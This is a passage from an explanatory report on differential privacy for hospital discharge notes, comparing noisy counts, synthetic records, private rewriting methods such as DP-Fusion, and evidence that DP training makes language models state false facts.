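Suppose the plan for a set of restaurant reviews contains long waits (318.4), friendly staff (271.9) and food quality (244.7). The verifier accepts a sentence that ranks long waits above food quality. It rejects a draft that mentions parking problems or claims that exactly 612 reviews complain about waiting. It also rejects personal names with titles, phone numbers, long quotations and any claim that one theme is more important than another, since the plan contains no measure of importance. After a rejection, the model tries again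 with the verifier's feedback. If it keeps failing, a template fills in the text. The checks, the retries and the template are all post-processing.

Razeghi states that the verifier establishes only that a report is consistent with the plan. A report can pass every check and still be wrong about the hospital's patients. The program that assigns concepts matches similar wording, so it might count a note that says "no history of falls" towards falls. The verifier would then approve a sentence based on the inflated total. Noise can also put two themes with similar counts in the wrong order, and the report omits any theme that misses the top ten without mentioning the omission.

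The totals are easy to misread as well. Each review can split its weight among three concepts, so a total of 318.4 for long waits doesn't mean that 318 reviewers complained. DP-SPIN's instructions forbid the model to treat the totals as record counts. Even so, one generated summary of finance complaints reports "moderate concerns regarding incorrect information on credit reports". "Moderate" was the plan's label for the size of the total, but most readers would think it means people were moderately concerned.

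The verifier applies the strict check only to an audit version, in which every theme has a code that links it to the plan. The model uses the same plan to write a separate, more readable version without the codes, which is the text that people read.

Urania has a more extreme form of the problem. If a cluster is empty but noise lifts its count above the threshold, the program gives it random keywords, because leaving it out would reveal that it was empty. The writing model then describes a topic that perhaps nobody discussed. A high threshold makes this rare.

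A member of staff could check the report against the original notes, but the privacy guarantee wouldn't cover any corrections the hospital then made.

### Simple counts scored about as well

Razeghi compared DP-SPIN at ε = 1 with three other private releases: a noisy count of common keywords, a noisy count of categories already attached to the records, and his own version of Urania with ten clusters and a public keyword list. An OpenAI model wrote the summaries, and a judge model scored them from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the average scores for coverage, insight and faithfulness, in that order.

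| Release | Finance complaints | Beauty reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SPIN | 4.7, 3.7, 4.7 | 5.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 4.7, 3.3, 5.0 |
| Keyword counts | 5.0, 3.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 3.7, 5.0 | 5.0, 4.0, 5.0 |
| Category counts | 5.0, 4.0, 5.0 | 5.0, 3.3, 5.0 | 5.0, 3.3, 5.0 |
| Urania-style clusters | 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 4.3, 4.0, 3.7 |

Each average comes from three summaries, so a gap of 0.3 amounts to a one-point difference in the judge's score for one summary. DP-SPIN also had 5,000 restaurant reviews, while the other methods had 2,000. The table gives no good reason to prefer DP-SPIN to plain counts.

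The judge had only the release and the summary, not the records, and was instructed not to penalise a method for information missing from the release. For the two review collections, the only categories were high, medium and low ratings. Summaries that included little more than the fact that high ratings were the most common got full marks for coverage and faithfulness. The scores therefore measure how well a model put a release into words, not whether the release was useful.

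People who file finance complaints choose an issue from a detailed official list, and noisy counts of those issues did at least as well as DP-SPIN on every score. Hospital notes similarly usually have diagnosis codes attached. If the codes cover what the managers want to know, the hospital can publish noisy counts of them and ask a model to write up the counts, without any program interpreting the notes. DP-SPIN is more attractive for matters that the codes leave out, such as patients who went home without understanding their medicines.

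### Making artificial records

Counts can't show what a record looks like, but a hospital can release artificial discharge notes that do. Methods from Amin and colleagues and from Vinod and colleagues produce such notes, but each batch of real notes yields only a limited amount of text. Other methods fix the limit on privacy loss in advance, however many notes the hospital later generates.

One way to make synthetic records is to fine-tune a language model on the hospital's notes with DP-SGD, often with a label such as the diagnosis at the start of each note. The hospital then prompts the model for new notes with each label.

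Another method steers a public model without training it. As a model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. *EPSVec* (2026) finds the direction in which the activations for the private records differ from those for artificial records in a similar format. It adds noise to this "dataset vector" once, then adds the vector to the model's activations whenever the model writes, which makes the text more like the private records. Like most of the DP inference methods, this requires an open model.

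A third approach, private evolution, works with commercial models. A public model writes many candidate texts, and each private record counts as a vote for the candidates most similar to it. The curator adds noise to the vote counts, and the model writes variations on the winners. Each round of voting uses some of the privacy budget.

*SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches on nine collections of medical, financial and legal text, at ε between 0.5 and 4, by training classifiers on the synthetic records and testing them on real ones. The best method varied by collection. Private evolution often performed best on patients' posts about drug side effects, and steering performed best on passages from cancer research. A DP-trained diffusion model, which produces text by gradually removing noise from it, performed best on 620 discharge summaries. That model was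 also the least reliable, and its output became useless at small ε on several other collections.

On the cancer passages, a classifier trained on real text scored 71.7 out of 100. Training it on text from an ordinary generator lowered the score to 48.2 without DP and to between 9.7 and 13.0 with DP, hardly better than the 9.1 from always choosing the most common label. With text from the diffusion model, the score fell from 40.1 without DP to about 18 with it. Artificial text rarely matched real text even without noise, so differential privacy explains only part of the loss.

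The synthetic text was also better for collections that the models had probably seen in pre-training, so a hospital should expect results towards the lower end. Membership inference attacks sometimes revealed more than the stated ε should allow. Sun and colleagues think pre-training, which ε doesn't cover, may explain this too.

### Full-length discharge notes

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result with Term2Note, a system that writes complete discharge notes. Term2Note divides a note into up to six sections, such as examinations and medications, and extracts the medical terms from each. A one-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy then writes a new note section by section, using a list of terms and the sections it has already written. The system generates several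 versions and keeps the one that a medical language model scores as most fluent.

At ε between 2 and 8, classifiers trained on these synthetic notes performed about as well as classifiers trained on real ones at tasks such as predicting diagnosis codes. This result is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's. The difference is probably due partly to the amount of training data, since Term2Note learned from 122,000 notes and none of the benchmark's collections has many more than 10,000 records.

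The medical terms that Term2Note writes from also need protection. In a large sample of real discharge notes, more than half contained a medical term that appeared in no other note. In sections such as medications, over 96% had a unique combination of terms. Term2Note can add noise to the terms before it writes, but this step is optional. A hospital that skips it could publish an "artificial" note with one real patient's exact list of drugs and diagnoses, and the privacy guarantee on the model's training would not prevent this. The model that turns noisy terms back into readable ones was also trained on about 52,000 older discharge notes, which the researchers treated as public although they describe real patients.

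An artificial note may resemble a real patient's even when every step satisfies DP. The guarantee limits only how much the patient's own note raised the chance of a resemblance. Bao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings*, consider this too little protection for people with unusual records. Their system groups similar texts by their embeddings, releases a noisy average for each large group, and turns the averages back into text. It also aims to keep every artificial text at least a minimum distance from any real text that few others resemble. The system needs no trusted curator, because people's texts stay on their own devices and two servers that must not cooperate with each other combine encrypted reports. On four datasets, Bao and colleagues report results comparable to those of a leading method that does need a curator. The extra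 protection deliberately keeps rare cases out of the artificial collection, so it would contain little for a researcher studying rare diseases.

### Choosing what to release

| Release | What a report can say | Comparison between years | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy totals for fixed concepts | How prominent each known theme is | Direct | Anything not on the list |
| Private clusters with keywords | Which groups of records exist, including unexpected ones | Unreliable, because the clusters change | Small groups, and topics without a keyword |
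| Artificial records | What typical records look like in full | Rough | Whether any detail is true of a real patient |

To learn whether falls have become more common since last year, managers need a fixed list of concepts. As Razeghi points out, notes about falls may be scattered over several of Urania's clusters, and next year's clusters won't match this year's. But a fixed list would miss an unfamiliar side effect that sends patients on a new drug back to hospital. Urania might find those patients if there were enough of them to form a cluster. The cluster's description could mention the side effect only if the keyword list had a word for it, so the keywords should come from recent notes, even though this adds to the privacy loss.

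Artificial notes suit people who need material to work with, such as a software supplier testing a summariser or a researcher planning a study. They are a poor basis for a themes report. If 3% of the artificial notes mention bleeding, that figure may reflect the hospital's patients, the noise, or what the model learned about hospitals in pre-training, and a reader can't tell which. A noisy count of bleeding in the original notes at ε = 1 would be accurate to within about three patients.

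## Can a summary of one record be private for the person it describes?

Noisy counts and artificial records work because thousands of patients contribute to them. The disguised note that the hospital sends to outsiders comes from only one patient's record, so noise that hides that record also hides the case it describes.

### How much a private summary can tell its reader

Suppose the hospital protects the whole note, so that any other note could stand in its place. An outsider reads the summary to learn one yes-or-no fact, such as whether the patient has diabetes, and considers both answers equally likely beforehand. With δ = 0, no summary can be more than e^ε times as likely to come from a patient with diabetes as from a patient without it. By Bayes' rule, the outsider can then be right with a probability of at most

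e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The same formula limits a membership inference attacker who starts with a 50% suspicion, because the definition applies equally to honest readers and attackers. The hospital could reach the limit by stating the true answer with this probability and the false one otherwise. But nothing else in the summary could then depend on the note, because that one answer would use up the whole privacy budget.

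The limit falls as the number of possible answers grows. If N answers are equally likely beforehand, it is e^ε / (N − 1 + e^ε).

| ε | One yes-or-no fact | Main diagnosis, from a list of 200 | Ten yes-or-no facts, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing without a summary | 50% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 94% | 74% |

A δ of 10⁻⁶ hardly changes these figures. At ε = 1, the summary is nearly useless to a reader who wants the diagnosis. At ε = 8, it could be useful, but an attacker could learn the same things from it.

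A summary of one note can therefore be useful only if the privacy guarantee is weak, the protected unit is smaller than the note, or the reader is allowed to know what the note contains. The doctor's summary meets the third condition. For the disguised note, the hospital has to choose between a weak guarantee (a large ε) and a smaller protected unit.

### Rewriting every word

Many researchers have tried to rewrite whole texts privately before their owners share them. This is the local model of differential privacy, so every other text counts as a neighbour. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum warn in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) that a small ε in this model can make the data "essentially useless".

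The older methods replace one word at a time. A program converts each word into an embedding, adds noise, and picks a word whose embedding is close to the result. If the privacy parameter for each word is ε, the total for a text of n words is nε, or 500 for a 500-word note at ε = 1 per word. The guarantee also covers only texts of equal length, since the output always has as many words as the input.

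Some of these methods use metric privacy, a variant in which the bound is e^(ε × distance), so the guarantee is weaker between very different texts than between similar ones. The usual distance adds up the differences between words, so it grows with the length of the text while the stated ε stays the same. Mattern and colleagues argue that this hides the growth in total privacy loss without reducing it.

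Replacing words separately also damages the grammar. One such method, at ε = 8 per word, changed the part of speech of 17% of the words, for example by putting a noun in place of a verb. Nor does the rewriting reliably hide who wrote the text. Mattern and colleagues trained a classifier on rewritten film reviews to recognise which of ten people had written each one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.98 on the original reviews and 0.90 after rewriting at ε = 10 per word. The score for telling positive reviews from negative ones fell further, from 0.71 to 0.52.

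Paraphrasing gives more natural sentences. A language model reads the text and writes a new version, and its random sampling provides the privacy, as in DP inference. With only one record, though, all of it has to come from tight clipping or a high temperature. According to *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (2023), which introduced a method of this kind called DP-Prompt, a paraphrase of n tokens at temperature T has a total cost of

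ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T,

where b₁ and b₂ are the lowest and highest scores that clipping allows.

*With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) uses DP-Prompt at settings that give an ε of 1.14 to 1.6 per token, which adds up to about 570 to 800 over a 500-token paraphrase. Accounting with zCDP at δ = 10⁻⁶ lowers the total to roughly 150 to 250, which is still far too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. For the simple sum to be 1 at a temperature of 1, all the token scores would have to lie within 0.001 of each other. The best token would then be only 0.1% more likely than the worst, and the paraphrase would be random words.

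In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six rewriting methods on a customer review whose writer asks people not to share their name or email address. At a stated ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the review almost unchanged, including the request. At the same ε, DP-BART, which adds noise to a single representation of the whole text, produced unrelated phrases from a news site. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt produced a string of unconnected words and DP-BART produced nothing.

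The two methods differ so much partly because DP-Prompt's ε is per token and DP-BART's is for the whole text. To compare methods on one scale, Li and colleagues used the accuracy limit in reverse. They had a language model guess which of two texts was the source of a rewritten one, then converted its success rate into the smallest ε that would permit it. A success rate of 73.1%, for example, requires an ε of at least 1. DP-BART came out close to zero even where its stated ε was 1,000 or more, because its output had so little to do with its input. The per-token methods came out substantially higher. (Some rewriting methods have also had flawed proofs, which is a separate problem.)

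Garbled text does protect people. *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports that methods based on differential privacy removed most of the sensitive information from its test records, whereas removing identifiers left several records completely exposed. However, a hospital can't send a software supplier a discharge note as garbled as DP-Prompt's output at ε = 10.

### How DP-Fusion mixes two predictions

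Protecting a smaller unit is more likely to leave the text readable. *DP-FUSION* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2026), published at the machine learning conference ICLR, describes a method that protects only the marked parts of a document. The method would work as follows for the hospital.

1. A person or a program marks the sensitive spans in the note and sorts them into groups, such as names, dates and diagnoses.
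2. The program makes a public version of the note, with underscores in place of every marked span. For each group, it also makes a version that reveals that group's spans and no others.
3. A language model reads each version with a request to paraphrase it, followed by the paraphrase so far, and gives every possible next token a probability.
4. For each group, the program mixes the probabilities from that group's version with those from the public version. It gives the group's version as much weight as possible while keeping the mixture close to the public probabilities.
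5. It averages the mixtures over all the groups, draws one token at random, and goes back to step 3.

In step 4 the mixture is λ × p_group + (1 − λ) × p_public, with λ between 0 and 1. The mixture is "close" to the public probabilities if the Rényi divergence of order 2 between them is at most a bound d in both directions. The divergence never falls as λ rises, so the program can find the largest permitted λ by repeatedly halving the search range.

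Suppose the only marked group in Mrs Okafor's note is her diagnosis, sickle cell disease. At some point in the paraphrase, the model assigns "sickle" a probability of 1% given the public version and 90% given the version with the diagnosis. The relative probabilities of all other tokens are the same for both versions. The table shows the probability of "sickle" after mixing and the ε for a whole paraphrase.

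| Bound d | Probability of "sickle" | ε for 500 tokens at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 17 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 107 |
| 5 | 90% | 5,007 |

With d = 5 the bound no longer restricts this choice at all. The values of ε come from the formula that Thareja and colleagues give, which for a text of T tokens and m groups is

ε = T × ln(1 − 1/m + e^(2d)/m) + ln(1/δ).

Using more groups lowers each group's ε, because averaging reduces the influence of each one. It also brings the paraphrase closer to what the model would write from the redacted note.

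This guarantee compares a note that contains a group's spans with the same note with underscores in their place. An attacker choosing between two possible diagnoses is instead comparing two notes with different diagnoses, so the ε can double from 17 to about 34. The number of underscores also matches the length of the hidden text, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Results on court cases and medical reports

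Thareja and colleagues tested DP-Fusion on 100 cases from the European Court of Human Rights in which people had marked eight types of private detail. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. The attacker knew the model and the method, saw the paraphrase and the rest of the document, and had to pick the hidden names, codes or dates from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

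Perplexity measures how well each method's token probabilities predict the original document. Lower is better, and 1 is perfect. The averages in the ε column aren't directly comparable because DP-Prompt protects the whole document and DP-Fusion protects one group of marked spans.

| Method | ε | Perplexity | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the original | no limit | 1.03 | 62.7% |
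| Paraphrase of the redacted version | see below | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, d = 0.01 | 16 | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, d = 0.1 | 66 | 1.43 | 29.3% |
| DP-Prompt, loose clipping, low temperature | 194,000 | 4.26 | 56.7% |
| DP-Prompt, loose clipping, high temperature | 108,000 | 8.44 | 28.7% |
| DP-Prompt, tight clipping, high temperature | 11,000 | 42,692 | 17.3% |

DP-Fusion is clearly better than DP-Prompt, but it hardly improves on redaction. The attack rates for redaction and DP-Fusion are so close that chance could explain the differences, since 100 cases with three kinds of detail give only about 300 attacks. A judge model comparing paraphrases for content rated DP-Fusion above redaction 45% of the time at the strict setting and 56% at the looser one.

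Redacting the marked spans gives a stronger formal guarantee than DP-Fusion does with the same marks, although Thareja and colleagues present the guarantee as DP-Fusion's advantage over redaction. A paraphrase that a model writes from the redacted version can't depend on the marked spans, so its ε for them is 0. DP-Fusion has a weaker guarantee but is meant to produce a more informative text.

DP-Fusion keeps much of a passage's information only at much looser privacy settings. In one test, a model answered multiple-choice questions about short passages from the court cases. It got 98% right after reading the originals and 34% after reading redacted versions, where guessing would give 25%. With all the marked spans in a single group, DP-Fusion's versions gave 37% at d = 0.01, 60% at d = 5 and 85% at d = 10. Attack success on the court cases also rose across those settings, from 26% to 46%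 to 56%.

The results on medical text look better at first. Thareja and colleagues used 181 clinical documents in which more than half of the characters were marked as private, so redaction left very little text. Redacted documents scored 0.50 for similarity in meaning to the originals, and the attack succeeded 12% of the time. DP-Fusion scored 0.63 at d = 5, with the attack again succeeding 12% of the time, and 0.83 at d = 10, where the attack succeeded 17% of the time. An unprotected paraphrase scored 0.84, but the attack succeeded 69% of the time.

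But three of those four attack rates are below the 20% that an attacker would get by guessing, so the attack was poor and a better one might recover much more. The formal guarantee isn't reassuring either, because a 500-token paraphrase has an ε of about 5,000 at d = 5 and about 10,000 at d = 10. The experiment shows that DP-Fusion can keep most of a medical document's meaning while defeating one particular attack, but informal safeguards can be supported by the same sort of evidence.

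DP-Fusion requires a moderate amount of computation. At every token, it runs the model once for the public version and once for each group, so eight groups require nine runs. These can happen in parallel, which keeps the delay close to that of a single run but takes more memory and computing power. The single-group version needs two runs. For both versions, the hospital needs an open model, as for most DP inference.

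### Missed spans, remaining clues and longer texts

The guarantee covers only marked spans. People marked the spans in the court cases, as *Keeping secrets with differential privacy* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, where the method originated, also points out. When Thareja and colleagues used an automatic tagger instead, it found 96% of personal names but did worse on identification codes. Average attack success rose from 27% to 38% for single-group DP-Fusion at d = 0.01, and from 28% to 51% for redaction. DP-Fusion therefore protected better than redaction in practice when the marking was bad, but its guarantee doesn't cover the spans the tagger missed.

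Medical text is harder to mark than court cases. *Sanitizing Medical Documents with Differential Privacy using Large Language Models*, a demonstration at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, explains that existing taggers perform poorly because what counts as private in a medical document depends on the context and varies between organisations and jurisdictions. The system learns written rules from a few marked examples, uses them to mark new text, and passes the marked text to DP-Fusion. Staff can read and correct the rules.

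Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, measured how well such rules work. One learned rule is to mark a specific type of heart failure in a patient's history but not a generic mention of a condition. Their score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of private spans found with the share of marks that are correct.

| Text | Learned rules | Best ready-made tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Court cases | 67.3 | 57.3 |
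| Finance | 45.5 | 44.7 |
| Clinical documents | 26.7 | 12.0 |

The learned rules more than double the score on clinical documents, but the new score, 26.7, is still very low. The measure is harsh because it counts a mark as wrong if it is one word too short, and the test set had only 16 documents in each field. Even so, no hospital should rely on automatic marking of this quality without a person checking it.

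Even perfect marking can leave clues in the unmarked text. Suppose the hospital marks "sickle cell disease" in Mrs Okafor's note but not hydroxyurea, a drug that doctors often prescribe for it. The summary can name the drug without breaching the guarantee, and a knowledgeable reader can infer the disease. Thareja and colleagues state that they assume one group's spans reveal nothing about another's. If the diagnosis and the drug are in separate groups, a reader can learn about the disease from both, and the two privacy losses add up. Putting them in one group avoids this, but someone has to notice the connection first.

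Other clues point to the person rather than the disease. In one of the court examples, the model's paraphrase of the redacted version leaves out the applicant's name but mentions "limited company stripping", an unusual crime, and Denmark. A reader could probably find the case by searching the court's published judgments. Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) propose a structured way to define and detect such indirect identifiers in medical texts in *Beyond De-Identification*. As the hospital marks more of them, the protected unit gets closer to the whole note, and the accuracy limit for whole notes begins to apply again.

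Each new token also adds to the privacy loss, so a longer text has a weaker guarantee. With one group at d = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, ε is about 9 for a text of 100 tokens, 17 for 500 and 25 for 900. Very long inputs are a separate problem. *DP-MIND* (2026) lists DP-Fusion among recent methods and finds that none systematically handles prompts of a million tokens.

### What to call a guarantee for marked words

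There are good reasons to accept a guarantee for tokens or spans. A strong guarantee for the whole note rules out a useful summary, whatever the method. But a hospital often knows which details would do the most harm, so it can set a strict limit for names and a looser one for dates. Within the marked spans, the limit holds against every attacker, including one who tricks the model with a prompt. An instruction to leave out personal details doesn't give that protection. The formal ε is also a worst case. An ε of 16 allows nearly perfect attacks, but real attacks on DP-Fusion at that value were far less accurate.

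None of this makes the guarantee cover the whole record. A patient who hears that a summary is "differentially private with ε = 1" will reasonably assume that the number covers their note, but it may cover only one token of the paraphrase, or only the marked spans. Li and colleagues accept that reporting ε per token has practical advantages, such as requiring less computation, but their comparison shows that it can badly mislead anyone who compares two methods.

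For most disguised notes, the hospital would do better to have a person check the marks, remove the marked spans and have a model paraphrase the rest. DP-Fusion is worth considering when the outsiders need a summary that partly reflects the hidden details and the hospital can tolerate the extra risk. If they need the details themselves, the hospital should give them access under a confidentiality agreement, because at any setting of ε, a summary that lets them learn the diagnosis would also let an attacker who has it learn the diagnosis.

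## Which facts are lost or invented under differential privacy?

Suppose three of the hospital's 10,000 discharge notes describe the same rare reaction to a drug. Doctors elsewhere would want to know about it, but a themes report with a strong privacy guarantee can mention it only rarely. With ε = 1 for each note, the three notes have a joint ε of 3, so the report can be at most e³ (about 20) times as likely to name the reaction as it would be if no patient had had it. If the report would name the reaction by mistake in one run in 10,000, it can name the real one in at most about one run in 500.

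The hospital can improve those odds only by accepting more false reports. Suppose it counts the notes that mention each of 1,000 possible drug reactions, adds Laplace noise to each count at ε = 1, and reports every reaction whose noisy count exceeds a threshold. Each note mentions at most one reaction, and only the reaction in the three notes occurred.

| Threshold | Chance that the report names the real reaction | Expected number of reactions in the report that nobody had |
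|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 25 |
| 6 | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 0.02 |

A reaction found in 13 notes would pass the threshold of 10 in 97.5% of runs. The threshold applies to the number of notes rather than their share of the total, so if a hundred similar hospitals pooled their notes, they would have about 300 cases and would almost certainly report the reaction. A single hospital can warn readers that its report may omit anything found in fewer than 13 notes, and it can tell the drug regulator about the three cases in confidence. The same limit helps explain why Urania lost topics and why Grislain's system did badly on rare diseases.

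DP training hides rare findings too. In the earlier DP-SGD example, the noise multiplier is 4, training runs for 100 steps, and each note appears in about ten batches. Over the whole run, the three notes can push the parameters in a shared direction by at most 30 times the clipping length. The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 40 times the clipping length, so it can easily hide their effect. A finding in 1,000 notes could push the parameters by up to 10,000 times the clipping length, far more than the noise, so the model can still learn common facts. In experiments, though, privately trained models lose some common facts as well and write false statements in their place.

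### What a privately trained model writes about new topics

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose training data ends in 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI products and related topics, most of them too recent for that data to cover, and 231 new articles about science, where the data already covered many of the concepts. The researchers then had the model write articles from their titles alone. Another language model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the percentage of claims that the real article supported.

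| Version of GPT-J | New AI topics | New science articles | Older articles left out of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points, while fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it by 0.9. At ε = 8 the model scored slightly below the untuned one, but Ramesh and colleagues accept that this gap may be noise. DP therefore removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning, but there is no good evidence that it made the model less truthful than the untuned one. The last column shows that DP didn't damage what the model already knew.

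Some of the gaps between the private and non-private models are also uncertain. On AI topics, the drop at ε = 16 was statistically significant when the researchers counted every generated article separately, but not when they compared the worst article for each topic (p = 0.08). The comparison by topic is safer because articles about the same topic aren't independent. The drop on AI topics at ε = 8 and both drops on science were significant in both comparisons. The size of the gap also depends on the checking model. With a small DeepSeek model as the checker, the gap on science at ε = 8 shrank from 2.6 points to 1.7, and it disappeared when GPT-J wrote at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.

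Human raters found a larger difference. Five graduate students checked claims from a sample of AI articles. For half of the articles, both the non-private model and the ε = 16 model had high automatic scores on the topic. In that half, the raters judged 51% of the non-private model's claims correct and 43% of the private model's. The real article supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Where both automatic scores were low, the models were about equally inaccurate (18% and 17% correct), but the real article supported 19% of the non-private model's claims and 9% of the private model's. The automatic checker also agreed less with the raters on the private model's text, so its scores may understate the damage. The sample covered only 30 topics.

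The models repeated many errors across articles. The non-private model described AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, as a tool for generating molecular structures. Both private models called it a video game and invented details about its enemies or its developer. Across all the AI topics, the model without DP repeated 49 true claims for every 100 false ones it repeated, and the model at ε = 8 repeated 34. A hospital therefore can't rely on generating a text several times and keeping the claims that recur.

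The model had to learn all of these facts in training. The doctor's summary is easier in this respect, because the facts are in the prompt and training mainly teaches style. The experiment doesn't measure how often a DP-trained summariser would misreport a note it can read. It is more relevant to a model that writes artificial notes or answers questions from what it learned in training.

DP pre-training had a larger effect. Ramesh and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size. VaultGemma scored significantly lower, with 43.2 against 51.9 on AI topics and 39.5 against 50.4 on science. Its science score was about the same as that of GPT-2 (39.1), a 2019 model that could not have been trained on the articles. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than DP, since nobody has trained a model that matches VaultGemma in everything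 except DP. Gemma 2, which shares VaultGemma's data mixture but is twice the size, scored 49.4 on AI topics and 50.3 on science.

### Why noise leads to false statements

To see why noise makes a model invent facts, rather than omit what it failed to learn or write something vague, the same researchers built a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. They created 25,000 possible statements about people, foods and places, made 2,000 of them true, and drew 200 training examples from the true ones. They then added Laplace noise to the count of every possible word pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. The noise gave some of these unseen pairs a positive count, so the model began to write them, and it produced more false statements as the noise increased.

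GPT-J behaved similarly. Under DP it spread its probability over more tokens, more so at ε = 8 than at ε = 16. But it also did this on the older articles, where its accuracy didn't suffer. The private and non-private models' sets of likely tokens did overlap less on new articles (about 0.62, where 1 means identical sets) than on older ones (about 0.71). This suggests that the false statements come less from the flatter distribution than from wrong tokens becoming more likely than right ones. If so, a lower temperature would not fix them, because it makes the leading token more likely whether or not it is right.

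DP inference may have the same problem. According to Ramesh and colleagues, *PEARL* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2026) found that private decoding increases false statements when a model answers from retrieved documents. *PEARL* attributes this to a similar flattening, which worsens conflicts between the documents and what the model learned in training.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried a remedy called ANADP, which adds less noise to the parameters that matter most and more to the rest. It scored 33.5 on AI topics at ε = 16 and 32.0 at ε = 8, about the same as ordinary DP-SGD. They also found gaps in its privacy proof, which doesn't account for the method's use of private gradients to allocate the noise.

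### How often a fact must recur

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Training took 15 passes through the data, and each pass included some facts once and others up to 60 times. They counted a fact as learned if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 50%.

Without noise, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared only once per pass through the training data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed even more repetition.

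These thresholds depend heavily on the set-up. The training set had only 580 sentences, and the program used batches of about 64, so it averaged the noise over very few examples. The definition of DP doesn't require such a loss. At ε = 6 per sentence, 60 copies of a fact have a joint ε of 360, which puts no real limit on learning that fact. A noisy count with the same ε would easily detect it.

A model trained on a hospital's 10,000 notes with larger batches should do better than GPT-2 did here. But it may still fail to learn a finding that 60 patients share, even though that finding would be safe to reveal. This is a good reason to base a themes report on private counts rather than on what a DP-trained model has learned.

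### Scores that miss the errors

Researchers often judge DP models by perplexity, which can miss factual errors because a false sentence can be just as fluent as a true one. On science topics, the articles that GPT-J wrote at ε = 16 often had better perplexity but worse facts than those it wrote without DP.

ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, has a different weakness: it counts shared words, so a wrong summary can outscore a correct one. Suppose the reference summary is "The patient was given 5 mg of warfarin daily". A summary that changes 5 mg to 50 mg shares eight of its nine words with the reference and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 89. "She took warfarin, 5 mg each day" is correct but scores only 38. Deschepper likewise warns in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* that automatic measures often fail to capture clinical relevance and safety.

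Judge models can check whether a record supports each claim in a summary, but omissions are harder for them to detect because they have to read the whole record, decide what matters, and notice what is missing. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include in their summaries. A judge model then checked whether an AI summary covered the 100 highest-ranked sentences. In a comparison pipeline, a language model decided which sentences were important instead.

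For each of 25 summaries, two clinicians reviewed up to ten suspected omissions flagged by each method. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the trained method and 3.3 from the comparison pipeline. A hospital that relied on a judge model alone could therefore miss many omissions. The trained method could also miss some, because it learns from doctors' past choices and may rank a rare reaction low if they seldom wrote about such reactions.

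A simple approval button also misses some problems. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* that doctors sometimes rated a summary positively and then described its faults in a comment.

### Errors in ordinary clinical summaries

Clinical summarisers make mistakes even without DP, so a hospital has to know the usual error rate before it can tell what DP adds. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on emergency visits. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports on a tool that doctors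 used for ten weeks on a 24-bed unit.

| Study | What clinicians checked | Inaccurate | Invented | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | – | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | 100 summaries | 10% | 42% | 47% |
| Stanford | 100 summaries | 20% | 2% | 25% |

The first row gives the rate per sentence, and the others give the share of summaries with at least one error. If 1.5% of sentences are invented and the errors are independent, about a quarter of 20-sentence summaries contain at least one. Models, records and definitions also differ. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports rates of 23–25% on reports of stroke treatment. Its fine-tuned open models are closer to what a hospital would train with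 DP.

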